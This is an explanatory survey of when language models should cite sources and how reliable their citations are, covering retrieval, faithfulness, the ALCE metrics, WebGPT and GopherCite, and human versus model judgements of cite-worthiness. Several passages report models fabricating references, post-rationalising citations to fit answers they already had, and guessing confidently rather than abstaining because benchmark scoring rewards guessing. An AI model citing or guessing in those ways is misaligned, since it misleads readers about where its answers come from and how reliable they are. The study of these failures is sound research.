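# When language models should cite sources, and whether their citations can be trusted

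## What a citation from a language model is, and how it can fail

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Chatbots, AI search engines and research assistants run on such models, and many of them attach citations to what they write. A citation may be a numbered marker, a link, an author and title, or sometimes a verbatim quotation. Telling readers which source a statement rests on is called attribution, and it lets them check the statement without having to find a source themselves.

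When a historian cites a letter, the footnote normally means that the historian read the letter and took the claim from it. A language model's citation looks the same, but the model may not have read the source or taken the claim from it.

### Citing from memory and citing from documents

A model with no search tool has only its parametric memory, meaning whatever it can state from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In training, the model predicts each token of a passage, and the training software shifts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. The passage leaves a small change spread over many weights, with no record of which document caused it. When a user asks for a reference, the model generates the author, title and year token by token, as it does any other text. It may well get a famous paper right, because the details recur throughout the training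 data. For an obscure one, it may produce a plausible name and title that belong to no real work.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, describes the gap as structural because current models keep no mapping from spans of their text to source documents and in general cannot recover one. *MedCite* (2025), a study of medical question answering, compared references generated from memory with references found by searching PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. It attributed the weakness of references from memory to next-token training and used only search for its remaining experiments.

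Outsiders can sometimes link a model's output to matching text in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for a model's words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure. The tool splits the output into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks up the longest run of text that also occurs in the training corpus. It then adjusts runs that break off mid-word and discards any run that sits inside a longer one. For example, a sentence about Celine Dion's birth in Quebec leads to pages with the same wording. The method needs the training data, which, according to Mossel, none of the major commercial developers publish. A match also shows only that the words occur in the corpus, and the model may have learned the fact from many other pages.

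Developers can also build the record into the model. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) inserted document identifiers into the training text and then trained the model to name them when answering. This worked when the researchers also augmented the training data. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) provides a benchmark for the same skill, using document titles as identifiers and including some fictional documents that no model could have seen before. Such work is rare. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) surveyed 134 papers in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* and found that 25 dealt with citing from memory. Most of those 25 only measured how existing models behave.

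The common alternative is retrieval-augmented generation. Software sends the user's question to a search engine or document index and adds the retrieved passages to the model's input before the model writes its answer. This helps with grounding, which means tying the content of an answer to documents. But Schreieder and colleagues point out that the standard version produces no references. A developer has to add them, typically by numbering the passages and instructing the model to write a number after each claim. The model predicts that number like any other token. It can also still write a sentence from memory and follow it with the number of a passage that happens to agree.

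Systems also differ in when they add citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes citing while writing, where the model produces text and citation markers in one pass, from citing afterwards, where a second pass looks for evidence for the claims in a finished draft. In the paper's tests with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, citing afterwards generally covered more of the relevant sources, while citing during writing was more precise for verifying single claims. The second pass cannot record where a sentence came from, because it looks for evidence only after the sentence has been written.

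Engineers can make part of a citation reliable. With Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model writes citations in a fixed format, and software parses them into quoted text and a location in the document. Anthropic guarantees that these pointers are valid, but not that the quoted text supports the sentence or influenced how the model wrote it.

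### Five questions about one citation

A person checking a sentence can ask five separate questions: whether the statement needs a source, whether the cited source exists, whether it supports the statement, whether the model used it, and whether it is suitable for that kind of claim. A source that does not exist cannot support the statement, but otherwise a good answer to one question is weak evidence of a good answer to another.

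Whether a cited source exists is the easiest thing to check. Models without a search tool often fabricate references, naming a work, case or web address that does not exist. Search prevents most of these fabrications, but a real source may still not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited three recent open-weight models on unsolved biomedical questions. Nearly all their citations led to real records, except that one model's clinical-trial numbers were mostly invented. Of 4,649 real citations, only 37.4% fully supported the claim beside them, 46.7% supported it in part, and the rest pointed to the wrong paper.

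The standard test for support, or citation correctness, comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* by Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". In their example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date, in February 1943, and the album's release date, in November 1968. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but a hearer can work it out, so the statement passes. To test a fragment such as "he was 25 years old", one must first fill in its missing parts from the conversation. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out whether the source is any good and whether the statement is true, so a false statement can pass if the source makes the same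 mistake.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers Berlin and cites a document that says so. If the answer came from the document, the citation is faithful. If the model produced "Berlin" from its weights and then matched it to the document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and in an experiment on one model they estimated that it accounted for up to 57% of citations in one condition. Because the output is identical in both cases, a researcher has to intervene to tell them apart, for instance by changing the document to name Munich and checking whether the answer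 changes or the model falls back on other evidence.

Whether the model drew its answer from the cited document matters little to someone who only wants to know Germany's capital, since the citation is sound evidence either way. Wallat and colleagues argue that it matters in law and medicine, where documents are long and a reader learns little from quickly comparing a sentence with its source. There, a citation also serves as a sign that the model drew its answer from the document, and that trust is misplaced if the model only searched for a document that agreed with an answer it already had.

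A citation can be unsuitable even when the page is real and supports the sentence, and checkers most easily miss this failure. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical answer that cites a personal wellness blog where another system cites a government health agency. The researchers put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten models with search and graded 761,495 citations. They judged that 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject and that 30.6% distorted what the source contained. GPT-5's citations were more often distorted (42.3%) than unsuitable (8.0%), while a Claude Haiku model's were more often unsuitable (30.1%) than distorted (12.3%). Of all citations, 0.42% failed on suitability, fidelity and a third criterion, the purpose of the page, which is the share expected if the three failures were independent. A language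 model did the grading, though it agreed well with human annotators on samples, and the researchers could fetch only 58% of the cited addresses.

### When a sentence needs a source

The remaining question, cite-worthiness, comes before the others, and the decision it calls for has four outcomes.

| | The model gives a source | The model gives no source |
|---|---|---|
| **The statement needs one** | The reader can check it, if the source passes the other four questions | The reader must search alone or take the statement on trust |
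| **The statement needs none** | The marker takes up attention and verifies nothing of interest | Nothing is lost, as with "Would you like to learn more?" |

Both errors can occur in one sentence. Wallat and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attached five citation markers to the words "novel" and "the choice", the second of which only repeats the question. It attached none to "three months", which was what the user had asked about.

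Researchers disagree about which statements need a citation. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, hold that every generated statement about the external world should carry a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because models make mistakes and readers differ in what they find obvious. They exempt little besides questions to the user and a system's remarks about itself. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) concluded from its results that not every statement requires a citation. The strict rule spares annotators from arguing about what counts as obvious. But it also empties the lower left cell of the table almost by definition, so an evaluator who adopts it has hardly any way to notice that a system cites too much.

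A model can add a citation marker, omit it, search before answering, or decline to answer. When a statement comes from memory, Wallat and colleagues think a faithful model should either cite itself or leave the citation out. Under Liu and colleagues' strict rule, leaving it out counts as a failure. The first position is meant to ensure that citations report how the answer arose, and the second that every claim can be checked. A source found after the answer was produced can help readers check a claim, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

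### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the question of support into numbers that a computer can produce. Their benchmark, ALCE, gives a system a question and a large collection of 100-word passages, and treats each sentence of the answer as a statement. A second model then judges entailment, that is, whether a text guarantees the truth of a sentence. Write φ(text, *s*) = 1 if the text entails *s*, and 0 if it does not. Let *C* be the set of passages that sentence *s* cites. Then:

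- The recall of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all passages in *C* together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. In words, it does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages manage without it.
- The precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has recall 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

An answer's citation recall is the average of its sentences' recall scores, and its citation precision is the average of its citations' precision scores. For example, an invented answer about the Eiffel Tower has five sentences and six citations to invented passages A to F.

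| Sentence | Cited passages and their content | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | A: the tower's location in Paris | 1 | A 1 |
| It opened in 1889 for the World's Fair and is 330 metres tall. | B: the opening in 1889 for the fair; C: the height; D: the iron structure | 1 | B 1, C 1, D 0 |
| Painters recoat it about every seven years, always in the same brown. | E: repainting about every seven years; F: the lifts | 0 | E 0, F 0 |
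| Its original permit ran for only twenty years. | none | 0 | – |
| I can add opening hours if you like. | none | 0 | – |

Recall is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 40%. Precision is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 50%. Passages B and C each support half of the second sentence, and the sentence needs both, so both count. D adds no further support, so it scores 0. E supports half of the third sentence, but no cited passage supports the colour. Every citation on a sentence scores 0 if the sentence isn't fully supported, so E scores 0 too.

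The last sentence lowers recall even though nobody would want a source for it. Gao and colleagues accepted this because they found that almost every sentence a model writes needs a source. Human annotators who followed Liu and colleagues would exclude the sentence and get a recall of 2/4, or 50%.

If someone replaces passage A with one that places the tower in Lyon and the model still writes "Paris", then its original citation to A was unfaithful. The model took the city from its weights and attached a passage that agreed. That citation still gets full marks for recall and precision under ALCE, because both formulas only compare the finished text with the passages and don't measure how the model produced the text.

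Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula also handles partial support poorly. If two passages contain the same half of a sentence and a third contains the other half, the formula marks both duplicates irrelevant, because the sentence is still supported when either one is removed. Liu and colleagues, who used human judges, count such citations if the sources together support the sentence and none does so alone. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation* likewise argues that ALCE's precision may penalize thorough citing, and redefines it.

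ALCE's automatic scores agreed with human judgements 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision on the benchmark's own data, but such scorers may be less accurate on other data. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers on several collections of human-labelled answers, and none was close to the best on all of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, one entailment model scored 0.90 on short claims but 0.53 on a set of long answers. It came first again on a different set of long answers, so length alone does not explain the drop. According to *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), researchers since ALCE have replaced the entailment model with a general language model as judge, or split sentences into single claims before scoring.

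ALCE's early results also compare the two ways of citing. Given five retrieved passages, the ChatGPT model of March 2023 reached a citation recall of 51.1% on open-ended "why" and "how" questions. When the same model answered from memory and software attached the best-matching passage to each sentence afterwards, its answers covered more of the correct points (18.6% against 12.0%), but citation recall fell to 15.5%. Often, a sentence was right but resembled no passage in the collection closely enough for the software to find a match.

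### History: 2021 to 2023

Researchers began studying citation by language models shortly before chatbots became a mass product. In December 2021 OpenAI published *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which describes a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. The model had commands to search, click, scroll and quote. The quote command stored an extract with the page's title and domain. The model wrote its answer only after it finished browsing, using the question and the stored extracts. The system therefore recorded provenance by design, at least for the extracts, which existed and which the model had as input when it wrote.

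WebGPT's references were mainly meant to help the people who rated its answers during training. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues nevertheless called references "far from a panacea". This kind of training rewards a model for picking evidence that raters find convincing, even if it is not a fair sample, and citations can make an answer look more authoritative than it deserves. In one test, WebGPT's answer, based on a poor source, was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

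The "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues dates from the same month. In March 2022 DeepMind followed with GopherCite, built on a model of 280 billion parameters and described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). The model wrote a claim, a document title and a quotation in a fixed syntax, and the software prevented invented quotes by allowing only exact wording from the document inside the quotation. However, the model wrote the claim first and then chose evidence to suit it. Menick and colleagues wrote that their method "makes no attempt to guarantee" that the evidence describes why the model made the claim.

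Human raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when the system could decline to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, which was early evidence that the option to decline is useful. Tests with questions built around popular misconceptions showed the limit of the approach, since the web also contains quotations that support false beliefs.

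In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to each of four public search chatbots (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) and had 34 annotators check the answers. On average, cited sources fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1% for YouChat to 68.7% for perplexity.ai, and precision from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat.

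Liu and colleagues also found that the systems with the most accurate citations received the lowest ratings for usefulness. The correlation was −0.96, but it was based on only four products. They attribute it to systems copying from their sources, which improves citation accuracy whether or not the copied text answers the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat reproduced well-sourced sentences about biological evolution.

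## Theory: when adding a source is worth it

### Reasons for and against a citation

Writers cite sources mainly so that readers can check what they say. *Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2023) argues that language models should do the same. A citation also credits the person who did the work, which is one reason news publishers want AI products to link to them. Showing readers how the writer arrived at a claim is also a matter of honesty, even if nobody follows the link.

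Writers may also have good reason to leave a citation out. A person who doesn't know of a source will omit the citation or look for one, but a language model may fabricate one. A real source can also mislead if the citation is post-rationalised, meaning it was chosen to fit an existing answer, because readers will assume the answer came from that source.

Citations also take up readers' attention, and a citation for common knowledge gives them almost nothing in return. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) draw on earlier research to argue that too few citations hinder checking, while too many make readers less satisfied, less efficient and less accurate in their decisions. Shaier and colleagues expect the same problem if a model backs every statement with many sources.

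### Rules for human writers

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a reliable published source to exist for everything in an article, but editors only have to cite it for quotations, material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and contentious material about people who are alive or recently died. Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources. The editor who adds a statement must supply any required citation, and other editors may delete the statement if that citation is missing. The policy quotes a 2006 email in which Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, preferred "zero information" to misleading or false information.

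For the third case, Wikipedia's essay on "likely to be challenged" advises editors to cite a source if, in their experience, the chance of a good-faith challenge is above 50%.

Wikipedia editors still disagree about whether obvious statements need citations. The Signpost's *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022), a reprint of a long-standing essay by Wikipedia editors, objects that someone once demanded a source for the fact that most people have five digits on each hand. According to the essay, the first one or two citations for a point are informative, but further ones start to look like an argument with other editors. Wikipedia's *Citation underkill* argues the opposite, because readers may think a statement without a visible citation is unsourced, and editors may then delete it.

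Redi, Morgan and colleagues (2019) built a taxonomy from this practice in *Citation Needed*. They first grouped the reasons that editors had typed into more than 200,000 "citation needed" tags, but set these aside because editors often used the field for dates, broken links and other things. They then condensed the guidelines of the English, French and Italian Wikipedias into 28 rules. They also asked 36 editors to judge sentences from top-rated articles with the citation markers removed.

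The taxonomy lists eight reasons to cite a source for a sentence and five reasons not to, including an "other" category in each list. A sentence needs a source if it contains a quotation or close paraphrase, statistics, a surprising or controversial claim, someone's opinion, details of someone's private life, a scientific claim, or a historical fact that is not common knowledge. It doesn't need one if it is common knowledge, if the article cites the claim elsewhere, if it is in the introduction and the body has the source, or if it describes the plot of a book or film that is the article's subject. When 35 English-language editors applied the taxonomy, they marked 255 sentences as needing a citation and 80 as not needing one. Historical facts, quotations and scientific facts accounted for about 80% of the 255.

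The editors also recognised nearly all the sentences that had carried a citation, but wanted one for many others as well. A small neural network trained on such articles was better at predicting which sentences had citations, with an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90 against 0.77 for individual editors. Part of the gap may arise because annotators, unlike authors, can ask for a source without having to find it.

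Universities put more weight on giving credit. Harvard's *The Exception* exempts common knowledge, meaning what is generally known to an educated reader, such as the molecular structure of water. Few people outside anthropology know that Franz Boas held the field's first academic post in the United States, but this fact is also exempt because no particular scholar discovered it. However, a student who repeats the historian R.A.C. Parker's judgement that Neville Chamberlain could have refused the Munich Pact must cite Parker. A guide from FHNW, a Swiss university, requires sources even for general knowledge because false information is so common; its own example misdates Joe Biden's election to the fall of 2021 instead of 2020.

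Harvard advises students to cite when in doubt, since the worst outcome is an instructor telling them that they didn't need to. That is good advice for someone who has the source in hand. Augusta University's *APA 7th Citation Guide*, a summary of the American Psychological Association's style rules, makes the condition explicit: "Cite only works that you have read". A student who follows this rule mostly has to decide whether the reader needs the source, but a language model's decision also depends on whether its source is any good.

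Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that Wikipedia editors may no longer use text from language models in new or existing articles, though they may accept a model's suggested refinements to their own writing. The new policy, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, gives the reason that such text often violates the site's core content policies.

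### A decision rule

A small calculation can combine the reader's need for a source with the risk that the source is bad. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a model has written a sentence and has a candidate source for it. Let

- *q* be the chance that the citation is sound,
- *B* the benefit to the reader if it is sound,
- *L* the harm to the reader if it is unsound,
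- *c* the cost of clutter, which the reader pays in both cases.

If leaving the sentence bare counts as zero, the expected value of citing is

*qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *c*.

This is positive when *q*(*B* + *L*) > *L* + *c*, so the model should cite when

***q* > (*L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L*).**

| Case | *B* | *L* | *c* | Cite if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claim | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
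| Trivial claim | 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.02 (never) |
| Ordinary claim, bad citation does less harm | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Ten times the stakes | 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| High stakes, harm grows faster than benefit | 10 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.89 |

For the ordinary claim, an unsound citation does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, so the model needs to be at least 84% sure that the citation is sound before adding it. For the trivial claim, the threshold is above 1, so even a citation certain to be sound isn't worth adding. This happens whenever *c* is greater than *B*, whatever the harm, and corresponds to the usual exemption for common knowledge.

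Higher stakes make each decision about whether to cite matter much more, but they don't simply call for more citations. In a medical answer, a good source is worth more to the reader and a bad one does more damage, so *B* and *L* both rise. If they rise in proportion, the threshold for citing hardly moves, and if *L* rises faster, the threshold goes up. A citation with a 90% chance of being sound is worth 0.3 for the ordinary claim and 4.8 at ten times the stakes. If the chance is only 70%, the loss from citing grows from 0.7 to 5.2.

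The value of *q* depends on what "sound" means. If the citation is meant to let readers check the sentence, the source has to exist, support the sentence and suit the subject. If it is meant to give credit or to be honest about where the information came from, the model must also have used the source, so *q* is the same or lower.

The human rules mostly concern *B*. An editor who has just read the source can assume *q* is close to 1, so the formula reduces to citing when *B* > *c*. Here *B* = *pv*, where *p* is the chance that someone will doubt the statement and *v* is the source's value to someone who does. Wikipedia's 50% threshold fits this formula if *v* = 2*c*, meaning the source is worth twice its clutter to someone who doubts the statement.

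For AI products, *q* matters much more. At the 74.5% precision that Liu and colleagues measured in 2023, the average citation does more harm than good if *L* is 4 (−0.475) but is worth adding if *L* is 1 (+0.29). The value of a citation therefore depends heavily on how many readers open the source before relying on the claim, because those readers can catch a bad citation.

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) apply similar reasoning to whole answers. They assume that wrongly affirming a scientific claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it, and that declining to answer carries no penalty. Their system splits a claim into conditions, uses a separate entailment model to compare each one with the evidence, and answers only if the resulting confidence score reaches a threshold. Across six models and two benchmarks, accuracy differed only modestly between models,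 but withholding low-confidence answers substantially reduced errors. Because the score comes from comparing texts, the method doesn't depend on whether a model's stated confidence can serve as *q*, which has to be tested experimentally.

### Searching, hedging and leaving things out

A model with a search tool can try to raise *q* before deciding whether to cite. Suppose it remembers a reference for the ordinary claim with *q* = 0.6. Citing it has an expected value of −1.2, so leaving the claim uncited is better. If a search would find a source with *q* = 0.95, citing that source would have an expected value of 0.55, and the search is worthwhile if the time and money it takes are valued at less than that. At ten times the stakes, this limit rises to 7.3, so high stakes are mainly a reason to search.

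*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice between memory and search as a matter of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. An overconfident model skips searches it needs, and an underconfident one wastes time looking up what it could have answered correctly from memory.

If a search finds nothing or isn't possible, the model can label a statement as coming from memory. This warns the reader but gives them nothing to check the statement against. The model can also hedge or leave out doubtful details. For example, if only the year of a source is in doubt, the model can give just the author and subject, so the reader still has something to search for.

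The last option is to drop the statement. The calculation gave a bare sentence a value of zero, but a bare sentence can do harm if it is false. If it is worth *V* when true and does harm *H* when false, the model should include it only if the chance that it is true is above *H*/(*V* + *H*). For a drug dose, *V* might be 1 and *H* might be 9, so the model would have to be more than 90% sure. Wales's preference for no information over false information amounts to assuming a large *H*.

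### Why a model may cite below the threshold

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why models guess, in two parts. One concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns the distribution of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, which is to classify a given text as valid or erroneous. Anyone can turn a language model into such a classifier by checking whether the probability it gives the text exceeds a cutoff. Errors in classification then imply errors in writing:

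error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classification) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small at this stage. If there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, the last two terms are small. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can recognise one it has never seen. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

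A paper's subject doesn't determine its year or page numbers, so references to obscure works are arbitrary facts, like birthdays. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chat systems, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The systems gave three different titles and three different years, all wrong.

The other part explains why models don't admit ignorance after further training. Most benchmarks, including nine of the ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and abstaining scores 0, so abstaining is never the best choice. Developers who select models by these scores favour the ones that guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident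 answers to hedged ones, and that training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model.

Right-or-wrong scoring sets both *L* and *c* to zero in the decision rule, so the threshold also falls to zero and any reference with a chance of being right is better than none. Citation recall has the same weakness when used alone, because a bad citation scores no worse than none. Citation precision counteracts this weakness.

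Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target *t* in their instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the model is more than *t* confident. This is the decision rule with *B* = 1 and *c* = 0, and a penalty of 4 corresponds to a target of 0.8. They also point out that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because scoring without such a penalty still rewards a guess whenever a search fails to produce a confident answer.

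The argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from that scoring, and Kalai and colleagues didn't test the argument on citations. Penalties can also go too far, since Hu and colleagues note that teaching a model to say "I don't know" risks making it withhold things it knows.

### Four rival policies

Liu and colleagues' strict rule and FHNW's guide come close to requiring **a citation for every claim**. People usually complain that this clutters the text, but a product can hide citations until the reader asks for them. A worse problem is that the policy encourages fabrication and post-rationalisation, because a model that keeps a claim without a good source must either attach a poor one or break the rule. Deleting every claim it can't source would avoid this, but would also remove many true and useful statements.

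**Citing selectively** is the approach Wikipedia and Harvard take, and Ando and Harada want citations to focus on the most important information. It also follows from the decision rule. But the model that makes the mistakes also decides which statements can go without a source. If it is confidently wrong about a date, it may treat the date as common knowledge and cite nothing, even though this is where a reader most needs a source. On Wikipedia, other editors can challenge such a sentence, but a chatbot's answer often has a single reader, who may have asked because they didn't know. Unless the model labels what it states from memory, that reader also can't tell whether a sentence has no source because everybody knows it or because the model had none.

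**A ban on citing from memory** would hold models to the rule that people should cite only what they have read. A model has arguably "read" its training data, but it can't go back to a passage to check it. Harvard tells students who have met an idea in several places to cite the most reliable source or the one that most shaped their thinking, and a model has no record of which source most shaped its answer. A ban would prevent most fabricated references, though not post-rationalisation. It would also remove correct references to famous works, where *q* may be close to 1. With *q* = 0.98, an ordinary citation is worth 0.7, and a reader without search results would lose a useful lead. A model could instead give such a reference and say that it is from memory and unchecked.

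Shaier and colleagues propose that models point users to the parts of their training data that support their outputs. Under their test, text needs no citation if its source is obvious, as in translation or summarisation. Otherwise, the need for a citation depends on whether the text is meant as objective truth. Factual answers from memory always need one, while conversation and creative writing sometimes do. Their table of examples includes a citation for the statement that the current president is not a penguin, so the test does not exempt common knowledge.

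To make this possible, developers would keep track of where each training text came from and teach the model to generate statements and citations together. Shaier and colleagues argue that this would be faster than search, would work without access to outside documents, and would help speakers of languages in which searches find little. They also warn that users may trust a cited statement without checking it, and that a model could cite private material, such as patient records, accidentally included in its training data. They say the proposal would give authors credit but concede that it doesn't solve copyright problems.

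Shaier and colleagues' proposal requires only that the cited text support the answer, even if that text was not the reason for the output. A search engine can also find supporting text, including pages published after the training data was collected. Shaier and colleagues themselves warn that many documents still name Barack Obama as president. Their proposal would therefore be most useful where search is unavailable or poor. To show where an answer came from, developers would need evidence that a particular document influenced it, and tools that match a model's words to its training data don't provide that evidence.

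## Comparisons of human and model judgement about which sentences need a source

To follow the decision rule, a model has to estimate how much a source for a given sentence would help the reader. Most tests of this skill check whether a program can guess which sentences in a finished article or paper had a citation. In February 2026, Ando and Harada instead asked people which sentences they would want a source for, and put the same question to language models.

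### Predicting where authors put citations

The easiest way to collect examples of human judgement is to use existing writing. Researchers take well-referenced text, record which sentences have citations, delete the citations and train a program to predict which sentences had them. Redi and colleagues did this with Wikipedia articles in 2019. *CiteWorth* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) applied the same method to 1.2 million sentences from scientific papers in ten fields. About 32% of the sentences had a citation.

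Deleting a citation can leave a phrase such as "as shown by" at the end of the sentence, which reveals that a citation was there. Wright and Augenstein therefore kept only paragraphs in which every citation came at the end of its sentence, and they also searched for leftover phrases. In a manual check, 98.1% of their sentences were free of such clues, compared with 92.8% after simple deletion.

The best program reached an F1 score of 67.5 out of 100 when it read whole paragraphs, but 62.1 when it saw one sentence at a time. The rest of a paragraph can explain why a sentence has no citation. In one paper, a sentence mentions a technique from the authors' previous work, but the citation comes at the end of the paragraph. Fields also differ in how they cite. A program trained on chemistry papers scored 56.9 on computer science papers, while one trained on computer science papers scored 62.0.

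When an author forgets to cite a source, this approach wrongly treats the sentence as not needing one. Wright and Augenstein tried a training method that leaves open whether uncited sentences need a source. It caught 82% of the cited sentences, up from 68%, but more of the sentences it flagged had no citation.

### People choosing between two sentences

Ando and Harada sorted the tags that Wikipedia editors use to flag problems in sentences, such as "vague" or "dubious", into eight categories and drew 750 tagged sentences from each. They arranged these 6,000 sentences into 3,000 pairs, each combining two different categories, and 402 paid participants chose which sentence in each pair should get a citation. Only one person's judgement counted for each pair. After removing 404 pairs that contained something other than a proper sentence, they had 2,596 left, or about 93 for each of the 28 combinations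 of categories.

The table gives the share of judgements in which people chose each category. The first column of figures is a simple average over the other seven categories.

| Category | What the editors' tags mark | Chosen on average | Chosen over medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical content | A health claim without a source | 62.8% | – |
| Unclear | Text that is hard to understand | 51.5% | 33.7% |
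| Jargon | Overly technical wording | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| Point of view | A biased or one-sided statement | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| Doubt | A dubious or disputed statement | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| Sic | An error copied exactly from the source | 47.1% | 40.4% |
| Missing information | No indication of who, when, which or where | 46.7% | 38.5% |
| Vague | Vague or ambiguous wording | 43.8% | 24.1% |

People preferred a source for the medical sentence whichever category it was paired with, most often against vague sentences (75.9%) and unclear ones (66.3%). Ando and Harada suggest that people also want citations to pin down the meaning of text that is hard to follow, since they chose unclear sentences over those with missing information 58.0% of the time. But with about 93 pairs per combination, chance can move a share by ten percentage points, and no preference between two non-medical categories was stronger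 than 58.8%, so only the preference for medical sentences is well established.

Even that preference may have arisen either because the medical sentences were about health or because they made the sort of bare factual claim that leads an editor to ask for a source. Editors had tagged every sentence in the medical category "medical citation needed", and it is the only one of the eight categories whose tag means that a source is needed. Comparing these sentences with medical sentences that editors had left untagged would separate the two explanations.

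The tags mark faulty sentences, which also limits what we can conclude from the other results. An editor would normally rewrite a vague sentence, since a source wouldn't make it clearer. Chatbots mostly write fluent, specific sentences, and readers may use different criteria to choose which of two such sentences needs a source.

Forced choice is also limited because participants had to pick one sentence even if they thought that both needed a source or that neither did. Their answers therefore rank sentences by how much people want a source, but don't show how many citations people want in a text. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports that when people compare whole answers, they prefer fewer but more varied citations.

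### Eleven models on the same pairs

Ando and Harada gave the same pairs to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, none with access to search or other tools. The second column below shows how often each model chose the same sentence as the human judge. The last three columns show how often people and models chose a sentence of a given type when it appeared in a pair.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Tagged "citation needed" | Contains a number | Contains a personal name |
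|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 58.7% | 61.9% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 62.7% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen Max | 62.4% | 68.6% | 59.6% | 47.4% |
| Llama 70B | 61.6% | 74.8% | 57.7% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5% | 70.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | 61.2% | 68.6% | 61.6% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.6% | 70.0% | 55.8% | 42.5% |
| Mistral Large | 59.6% | 61.2% | 56.7% | 45.4% |
| Mistral Small | 57.3% | 64.5% | 48.0% | 43.9% |
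| Command R+ | 56.5% | 60.4% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3B | 56.3% | 66.1% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Llama 1B | 50.0% | 52.9% | 49.7% | 49.7% |

Llama 1B reached 50% agreement, the same as guessing. The five leading models are within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so their order may be due to chance. A rule that always picked the category people preferred in each combination would agree with them on about 57% of pairs. The leading models did better than that, so they must have responded to something in the sentences beyond the category.

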